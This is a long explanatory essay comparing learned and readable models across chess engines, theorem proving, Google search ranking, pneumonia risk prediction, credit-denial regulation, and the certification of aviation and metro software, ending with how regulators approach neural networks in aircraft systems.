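Stockfish's record supports both Sutton and Brooks. The network outplayed rules built on decades of chess expertise, as Sutton would expect. But it also depended on Nasu's scheme for updating the first layer, and its inputs for threatened pieces are the kind of human contribution Brooks had in mind. The two disagree more about what researchers should do next than about what happened. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress, while Brooks thinks nobody has yet managed without it.

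Sutton and Brooks have both since applied their arguments to newer systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton argued that AI trained on human data was approaching its limits and would have to learn mainly from its own experience. Later that year, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models, which learn from text people have written, might be overtaken in the way his essay describes. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks pointed out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all rely on methods people designed for preparing the data, such as dividing text into short pieces. Robots have no comparable method for touch, so he doubted that they would learn to use their hands from videos.

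### Accuracy, upkeep, computing power or benchmarks

The simplest explanation for the change is that learned models were more accurate, and in chess this is clearly the main one. Stockfish's developers accepted a search that ran at half speed because the program won more games.

Computing power better explains when the change happened. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a similar type of network to read handwritten digits by 1989, but AlexNet also needed fast graphics cards and over a million labelled pictures. The first Stockfish networks are a partial exception. They ran on the same ordinary processors as the hand-written evaluation, and one person or a small group could train a good one in a few days. Stockfish had lacked a network fast enough to use inside its search. Later networks took much more computing, and the training for version 19 used hundreds of billions of positions.

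Developers remove old code after a learned model has won because the program is then easier to maintain. In 2023 Stockfish's maintainers gave up a little playing strength to delete a quarter of their program. But easier maintenance was not why they had adopted the network in 2020, and learned models can also be hard to maintain. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that changing any one input to such a model can change how it uses all the others. Heckerman and Horvitz had found a similar problem in rules, but with a learned model an engineer cannot look for the cause by reading the weights.

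In translation, BLEU underrated rule-based systems, which made the learned models' lead look larger than it was, and none of the tests described here measured how readable a system was. This probably sped up the change but did not cause it, since most users of translation and chess programs want good translations or strong moves. Organisations that have to explain or correct individual results may value readability more, and Google kept much of its search ranking hand-built for years after it switched to learned translation.

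### Learned proposals and checked proofs

In mathematics, a learned model can work with a symbolic system instead of replacing it. The model proposes a proof and a proof assistant checks it, so nobody needs to understand how the model found the proof. CompCert's verified checkers accept or reject the output of unverified code in much the same way.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success of this kind. At each point in a proof, Lean shows what is known and what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's neural network suggests a next step, and Lean either rejects it or shows what is left to prove. A search explores the most promising sequences of steps. DeepMind's training procedure uses each completed proof to improve the network, which can therefore learn from millions of problems without people marking its answers. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates easier or related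 versions and trains on those before trying again.

In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Mathematicians had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the results relied on those translations being correct. If one had been wrong, AlphaProof might have proved a different statement from the one in the contest.

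By 2026 AI models were proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day. AlphaProof had worked inside Lean from the first step, but here the Lean check came after the proof was complete. The check is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on the finished proof and the formal statement.

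Stockfish's search also checks its network's evaluation of a position by looking a few moves ahead, but it uses the same network to score the positions it reaches. Lean can reject an invalid proof step without relying on the model that proposed it, but only where someone has written a statement precise enough to prove.

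## Why did some organisations keep models they could read?

Google switched to learned translation in 2007, but in early 2025 its engineers still designed most of its search ranking by hand. This came out in the US government's antitrust case against the company. An expert witness interviewed two senior search engineers, Pandu Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim, and notes of the calls became court exhibits.

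### Ranking web pages at Google

For each search, Google finds tens of thousands of matching pages and narrows them down using signals, which are numbers that each measure one thing about a page. In *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), Kim lists three basic signals of relevance: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and how long users stay there before returning to the results. Other signals measure how trustworthy a page is. Google's Navboost records how often people clicked each page for each search over the past 13 months. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that it is "just a big table", according to Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*.

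Google has over 100 raw signals, which it combines into top-level signals. *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes each top-level signal T as a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals s₁, s₂ and so on:

T = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + … + wₙ log sₙ

If the weights w are fixed, doubling s₁ always adds the same amount to T, whatever the other signals are. Engineers also design each signal so that raising it always moves a page in the same direction. Nayak demonstrated an internal tool that shows the top-level scores of the ten results on a page and compares any two of them, so if the wrong page comes first, an engineer can see which signal put it there.

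Kim called almost all of these signals "hand-crafted", though most of those are partly learned from data. Engineers look at the data for a signal and pick a curve, often a sigmoid, which stays low, climbs around some threshold and then levels off. In extreme cases they set the threshold by eye, but for most signals they use regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data such as clicks and the judgements of human raters. The signals stay readable because an engineer can plot each one as a curve and adjust it.

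Kim explained that Google keeps a ranking system its engineers can understand because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". After embarrassing reports that a Holocaust denier's page came first for the search "did the Holocaust occur", engineers changed the ranking so that reliable pages appeared first. When companies began paying students 50 cents an article to fill websites with text that would attract searches, Kim started a team to measure page quality. Kim said Microsoft used machine learning to optimise very complex ranking functions, so its engineers had trouble working out where to fix them. Kim considered Google's easier repairs a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

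Both engineers had a reason to stress how much careful work went into the signals, because Google was trying to persuade the court not to make it share search data that competitors could have used to copy that work. Google also had far more users than Bing, so its lead may have had little to do with readable signals. But Nayak had given a similar reason for keeping readable signals when he testified in 2023. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* quotes him as saying that handing all of ranking to deep learning "makes it very hard to control".

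Google added learned models where the hand-built signals were weakest. RankBrain, introduced in 2015, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 pages, because running it on hundreds would cost too much. DeepRank uses BERT, a language model, to score how well a page answers a search. An internal document credited it with "significant relevance gains", although Nayak could not say precisely what it had learned. Google's engineers later found that they could break DeepRank's output into parts resembling traditional signals, and that combining these parts with the traditional signals improved the results. A third model, RankEmbed, turns searches and pages into lists of numbers and finds pages whose numbers are close to the search's. It is very fast but can do badly on unusual searches.

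Google now also answers many searches with text from a language model, and hand-built signals can't explain that text. In January 2025 Nayak said the company was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role. Google's Gemini app could already base its answers on pages from FastSearch, a product that relies on RankEmbed. Google doesn't publish its ranking formula, so outsiders can't tell how much of the readable design remains in late 2026.

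### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports on eight models they trained on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested on another 4,352, of whom about 11 percent died. One was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights.

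The researchers had each model pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. When any of the eight models picked about 30 percent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those picked had died. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

Rich Caruana, a member of the team, later wrote *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with Lou and colleagues. The paper compares the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best neural networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the 1997 data. On a second set of patients their lead was much larger, at 0.86 to 0.77.

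The second comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost by using a readable model. Its figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which predicted severe complications and admissions to intensive care as well as deaths. The paper's logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A model of 35 if-then rules learned from the same data scored 0.851, and the network's 0.863 was not significantly better.

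A similar rule-learning program had exposed a problem in one of the pneumonia datasets. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a doctor who followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

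The neural networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining. But Caruana and colleagues write that the team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, a network might have recommended sending them home too, and the researchers could not have discovered this by reading the model. The team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could simply change the weight on asthma.

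More test data of the same type would not have exposed the error. The asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low risk would have scored well. Cooper and colleagues stated that their 1997 study assumed a patient who was very likely to survive in hospital would also be very likely to survive at home, which was false for asthmatics.

The 2005 study depends on a similar assumption. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the neural network's advice would have cut the share of patients treated in hospital from 59 to 43 percent and saved about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. The network would have sent 394 of the test patients home, and only five of them had a bad outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The researchers called their estimate preliminary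 for reasons like this.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it treats every relationship as a straight line. If the weight for age is positive, each extra year adds the same amount of risk, at 25 as at 75. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1997 data in 2015 with a model that lets each finding have a curve of its own and also allows some pairs of findings to interact:

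g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p of death, and g turns it into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, such as age or temperature. Each fᵢⱼ is a function of two findings, which a doctor can view as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

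The training program first fits the single curves by combining many small decision trees. It then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains. The 46 findings in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and the final model used ten of those pairs.

The pneumonia model predicts a patient's risk of dying by adding up the values of all its terms. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 percent risk. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise that total to about −1.2 or more and the risk to about 23 percent or more.

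The table gives the AUC of five models on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
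| Additive model, single terms only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs predicted pneumonia deaths better than both opaque methods and practically tied with the better one on the other task. The table doesn't include neural networks, but the abstract of a talk on this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as matching the best networks the team had trained on the pneumonia data in the 1990s.

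Much of the additive model's improvement over logistic regression came from its curves. In the 1990s, doctors had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the exact numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The new model found the asthma pattern again, and two that the original team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The heart rate curve had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which revealed that every rate in that range had been wrongly entered as zero.

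A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but can't work out from the data how far to raise it, because hospitals had rarely left asthmatics without intensive care. Deleting the term may not remove the whole pattern, because the model may have learned part of it from other findings, such as wheezing. Heckerman and Horvitz had described a related problem in hand-written rules, where the meaning of a rule depends on which other rules are present.

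No one can read a very large additive model in full either. The model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk. For one high-risk patient, the top terms were numbers of recent hospital stays. For another, they were drugs that suggested aggressive cancer treatment. This method explains a single prediction well, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed if it mattered only for patients whose predictions nobody had checked.

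### Is there really a trade-off?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often accept opaque models when they don't need to. Many companies try to make an opaque model acceptable by adding a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects that this encourages bad practice. The simpler model can't match the opaque one in every case, because if it did, the company could use it instead. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Rudin wants people to build a readable model in the first place. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build one.

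Rudin supports this with an argument about how many good models exist. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, L* the lowest error that any available model can reach, and ε a difference too small to matter. The set of good models is then

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For many problems the set is large, because the data are too limited or noisy to single out one best model. If the set contains many different models, there is a good chance at least one is simple enough to read.

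In the 1997 pneumonia study, for example, five of Cooper and colleagues' models were about equally accurate but disagreed about many individual patients. When each model picked the 60 percent of patients most likely to survive, together they wrongly picked 144 who had died. All five picked only 33 of these patients, and 58 were each picked by a single model. One of the five models needed only nine findings and ten parameters, few enough that the researchers began turning it into a paper form.

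This argument suggests that a readable model probably exists but doesn't guarantee it, and someone still has to find the model. The argument also depends on how small a difference in accuracy must be to count as small. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even a slight gain in accuracy could be very valuable for a disease as common as pneumonia. A hospital that accepted their reasoning might choose ε so small that no readable model qualified.

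The argument is strongest for tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. In a picture, by contrast, the brightness of one point is almost no help in telling whether the picture contains a cat, so an additive model's curve for that point would be nearly flat. Adding pairs of points would hardly help, because a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Someone first has to turn the points into meaningful features, and in the ImageNet contest the features AlexNet learned clearly outperformed those researchers had designed.

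Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace opaque ones. One design classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph, such as the head, with parts of photographs from its training data. A person can look at the matching parts and judge whether the comparison makes sense. But an ordinary neural network still determines which parts count as similar, so only the last step is readable.

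Language poses the same difficulty, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Google's engineers preferred signals they could repair, but they still added DeepRank when they wanted a better understanding of language.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Google and the pneumonia researchers chose readable models for their own purposes, but American lenders also have a legal reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023).

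A traditional credit scorecard makes it easy to explain a refusal, because it gives points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. Suppose applicants score on average 60 points for their payment record, 45 for their level of debt and 40 for the length of their credit history, and a lender requires a total of 130. Someone with 20, 42 and 38 points has a total of 100 and is refused. The largest shortfall from the average is 40 points for the payment record, so the lender gives that as the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts this kind of comparison. Lenders often derive the points from logistic regression, which makes a scorecard another readable model fitted to data.

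A lender has more difficulty giving reasons for a refusal when its model combines facts in complicated ways. For example, a model might refuse only people who have both a new job and high debts. An applicant with both would get the loan if either one changed, so there is no single correct way to decide how much each contributed to the refusal. The lender can use a convention that assigns half to each, but with hundreds of interacting facts, different conventions can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

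In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The bureau did not ban opaque models or second models that explain them, but it warned that such explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders using the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms may not pick the nearest item if it doesn't reflect the real reason.

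The duty to give reasons is in Regulation B itself, and the circulars only interpret the law. The bureau has since withdrawn much of its older guidance, which Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026) tracks document by document. In April 2026 the bureau changed other parts of Regulation B, with effect from July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the main change was to remove the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be illegal for harming one group more than others, even unintentionally.

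Lenders now have less reason to examine their models for such effects. BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test models for discrimination, are among the plaintiffs challenging the change in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026).

Other American authorities have moved towards closer supervision. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency was giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI (PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026)). Colorado has adopted rules on automated decisions that cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may refuse a consumer's request for human review (PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026)).

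The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. Even a lender with a readable model therefore has to explain it in terms the customer can understand.

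A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for a person to explain and review an automated credit assessment. The EU's AI Act also classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which means it requires documentation and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

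None of these rules requires the model to be readable. A lender may use an opaque model if it can still give accurate reasons for each refusal. A readable model can also be unfair, because a rent record may stand in for race even when everyone can see how many points it is worth. As with asthma, someone has to know why the pattern is in the data before they can tell that the decision should not be based on it.

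## How do aviation and railways decide what software they accept?

An American lender can start using a new credit model without permission, and regulators usually examine it only later. An aircraft maker cannot deliver an airliner until an aviation authority certifies it, and a metro operator needs similar approval before a driverless train can carry passengers. Manufacturers therefore must produce evidence about their software before anyone relies on it. This should help analyzable designs, because an opaque design that performs better may never reach a customer.

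### Grading software by the harm it could do

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each system failed. The worst outcome for a system determines the level of its software, which determines how many of the standard's objectives the manufacturer has to meet.

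| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
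| E | None | 0 | No set coverage |

At level A, someone other than the person who did the work must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

DO-178C lets engineers choose the design, but they have to write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. Reviewers follow the links forwards to find unimplemented requirements and backwards to find code that serves no requirement. The engineers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. According to a report for the FAA, this measurement shows how complete the tests are and supports the claim that the software does nothing unintended. If no test reaches a line of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

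LDRA, which sells testing tools, defines statement coverage as running every statement at least once, and decision coverage as having every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take the spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing so that the brakes can grip. A simplified rule might extend them if the pilot has armed them (A) and there is either weight on both main landing legs (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Two tests achieve decision coverage, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the program would still pass both. MC/DC needs a set like this one:

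| Test | A: armed | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. The faulty program fails tests 1 and 4. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Trying every combination would take 2<sup>n</sup> tests, which for ten conditions means 1,024 tests instead of a minimum of 11.

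MC/DC cannot reveal that a software requirement is wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with its weight on one landing gear leg and its wheels not spinning fast enough. The software kept the spoilers retracted for nine seconds, as its requirements specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

### Letting a proof replace tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use formal verification as evidence. If a proof shows that a function meets its detailed requirements for every input, the manufacturer need not test the function against them. MC/DC, which measures how complete such tests are, no longer applies either. The manufacturer must instead show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains nothing extra. It must also justify its trust in the proof tool and still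 run some tests on the real hardware, since a proof relies on a model of the processor.

Airbus had replaced tests with proofs for some of the most critical software on the A380 before the DO-333 supplement existed. CompCert's qualification in 2026 made proofs about source code more useful. But DO-333 allows manufacturers to replace tests with proofs and doesn't require it. A company that already has test engineers and equipment will switch only if it expects a proof to cost less, as Intel did with the Core i7.

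### A metro line with proved software

The Paris transport operator, RATP, chose the method its supplier would use to develop safety-critical software. In the late 1980s it had introduced a train control system named SACEM. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that SACEM had already passed validation when track tests revealed unsafe behaviour. Software experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, then tried proving the program correct by hand and found safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. Abrial had invented the B method, a way of developing software and its proof together. RATP paid for an industrial version of the B tools, and in 1995 it required Matra Transport International to use B for the safety-critical software of line 14, the city's first driverless metro line.

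Engineers using B begin with an abstract specification and replace it with more detailed versions until they reach code. Suppose a controller must decide how far a train may go. The first version might allow any stopping point the train can reach without crossing occupied track, without describing how to find one. The second might check one section of track at a time and stop before the first occupied one. A tool called Atelier B lists what the engineers must prove about the second version, such as that the search always ends and never passes an occupied section. After these proofs, the second version can do only what the first allows. CompCert's theorem guarantees the same relation between machine code and its source. The final version uses only simple instructions, which a translator turns into Ada code.

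For line 14, engineers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, reports 27,800 statements to prove. Atelier B proved about 92 percent of them automatically, and guiding it through the rest took 7.1 person-months. That figure excludes writing the specification and the refinements. The proofs cover only the safety-critical functions and assume that the processor works. To catch hardware faults, line 14's computers attached a check code to the data, so that a malfunction would produce a mismatch.

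The line opened in October 1998. Testers had found no bugs after the engineers completed the proof, and Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. He ran RATP's safety analysis division, so he was judging his own organisation's policy, but eighteen years without a correction is remarkable for a program of this size. Proved software did not always work, however. Claude, a contributor to an online Ada forum, quotes slides about another controller whose software was entirely proved but could not stop trains precisely at stations because the specification was wrong.

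Siemens Mobility reports that a new control system on line 14, which it describes as a replacement for the original, carried its first passengers in February 2024. CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, maintains in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software developed with B still protects the line. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1998 code is still running.

RATP could not go on requiring B because European procurement rules protect competition between suppliers, and in the early 2000s only two suppliers used the method. RATP had to accept any other method with "an equivalent proving capacity". The European railway standard of 2001 highly recommended formal methods for the most critical software but also allowed companies to rely on testing, and some suppliers chose methods without proofs. RATP then developed tools to prove properties of a supplier's finished software.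 According to Bonvoisin, every use of this approach exposed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. The first use on a project cost about as much as a conventional assessment, but checking later changes was much cheaper. Replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation workload by roughly 25 percent.

### Fast processors with unpredictable timing

Flight software also has to finish its calculations on time. Caches make it hard to compute a tight worst-case execution time, and processors with several cores make it harder. The cores can run different programs at once, but they usually share a route to memory. Suppose a program makes 10,000 memory requests that take 50 nanoseconds each. Running alone, it spends half a millisecond on them. On a four-core processor, each request may have to wait for one from every other core, so the safe bound rises to two milliseconds. If the program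 spends most of its time on memory, this fourfold increase can cancel the benefit of having four cores. Researchers in real-time computing call this the "one-out-of-m" problem.

The waiting can be much longer than in this example. In 2019 Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun wrote programs to interfere with a neighbouring core and made a task on a popular embedded board run more than 300 times slower, even after dividing the shared cache between the cores. Ordinary flight software would not behave like this, but the experiment shows that an engineer can infer little from a program's typical running time.

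Aircraft makers buy too few chips to influence what chipmakers produce, and single-core processors were becoming scarce. At first, many aircraft makers used multicore chips with all but one core turned off. EASA published guidance on using several cores in 2022, and the FAA followed with matching guidance in 2024. The aircraft maker must identify every way in which programs on different cores could delay one another, prevent or limit those delays, and show that each program still meets its deadlines. It may verify the programs separately if it can show that they are well isolated. Otherwise, it must check their timing with all of them running. In practice, aircraft makers combine analysis with measurement, which is weaker evidence than a computed bound. The regulators still require programs to meet their deadlines but are more flexible about how aircraft makers demonstrate it.

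### Collision avoidance from rules to a table

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, follows rules that people wrote by hand. It tracks nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each one by its closing speed. If the result is below a threshold of about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also too close vertically, TCAS II issues an instruction to climb or descend. It chooses the direction by projecting both flight paths, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and comparing the resulting separation. The two aircraft coordinate by radio so that they do not both climb.

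In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a formal specification of TCAS II that pilots and engineers could read. But the rules interacted and were slow to change. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb, while the other crew was descending as TCAS advised. The system did not reverse its advice. A version with improved reversal rules came out in 2008, and European regulations gave existing aircraft until the end of 2015 to install it.

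For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory wrote down a model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and left a computer to work out the advice. The model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that giving advice a in situation s will lead to situation s′ a second later. A near collision has a high cost, while alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice has a small one. If C(s, a) is the immediate cost, the lowest expected total cost from a situation is

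J(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [ C(s, a) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would be closest. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. If staying silent leaves a 2 percent chance of a near collision and an alert reduces this to 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 0.02 for silence and 0.011 for an alert, so the system alerts the pilot. If the risk without an alert is only 0.5 percent, the expected penalty for silence is 0.005, so the system stays silent. The computer stores the expected penalty of each piece of advice for a grid of situations. In flight, ACAS X looks up the penalties for the present situation, allowing for errors in its sensors.

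In simulations based on recorded radar data, the Lincoln Laboratory team found that ACAS X was safer than TCAS II and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. Improving both is significant because a designer can easily reduce collisions by alerting pilots more often, but pilots who receive too many false alarms may begin to ignore them. The result depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real traffic.

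ACAS X is less readable than TCAS II because nobody can understand a table of millions of entries by reading it. But the model and the costs are readable, and an engineer who wants different behaviour can change them and recompute the table. The engineers could not derive the right costs from theory, so they adjusted them until simulated encounters went well. The finished table can also be analyzed. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved the conditions under which a given piece of advice is safe, and compared the results with a development version of ACAS X. In some cases, the table's advice conflicted with the theorem.

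### What Reluplex proved about the compressed table

Researchers at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to compress the oversized table of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: do nothing, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right.

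Guy Katz and colleagues, also at Stanford, developed Reluplex in 2017 to prove properties of these networks. Each of a network's 300 neurons has two modes: it outputs zero if its total is negative, and the total itself otherwise. In each mode, its output is a linear function of its input. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1, one neuron that computes n = max(0, x − 0.5), and the output 1 − n. Checking both modes proves that the output is never below 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then n is 0 and the output is 1. If x is larger, the output is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. With 300 neurons there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex makes this manageable by considering a neuron's two modes separately only when it has to, which rules out huge numbers of combinations at once.

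For one property, Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested would rate doing nothing as the best option when an intruder was straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In the original results, it also found inputs that violated two of the ten properties Katz's team tried, and it ran out of time on another, although researchers at the German Aerospace Center later credited it with proving all ten.

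The proof about the intruder straight ahead covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles and speeds. Reluplex also checks only one decision at a time, while a real encounter involves a series of decisions and depends on how both aircraft respond. It models the network with exact numbers, but a flight computer rounds them. And if the original table gives bad advice, a network that copies it perfectly will give the same bad advice.

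### Rules for learned models in late 2026

DO-178C fits learned models badly. An engineer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but can't do the same for a single weight in a neural network. Test coverage is uninformative because it is so easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100 percent. The aircraft electronics maker Collins Aerospace (2023) asked how anyone could show that training had not introduced unintended behaviour. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety in such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

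The FAA has been learning from individual projects. Collins proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software is only level D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage. Collins supplied evidence about the training data, the conditions in which the network would operate and its test results, and the FAA approved this approach as a way to comply with existing rules. The FAA's first approvals are for models that stop learning before they enter service. The US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

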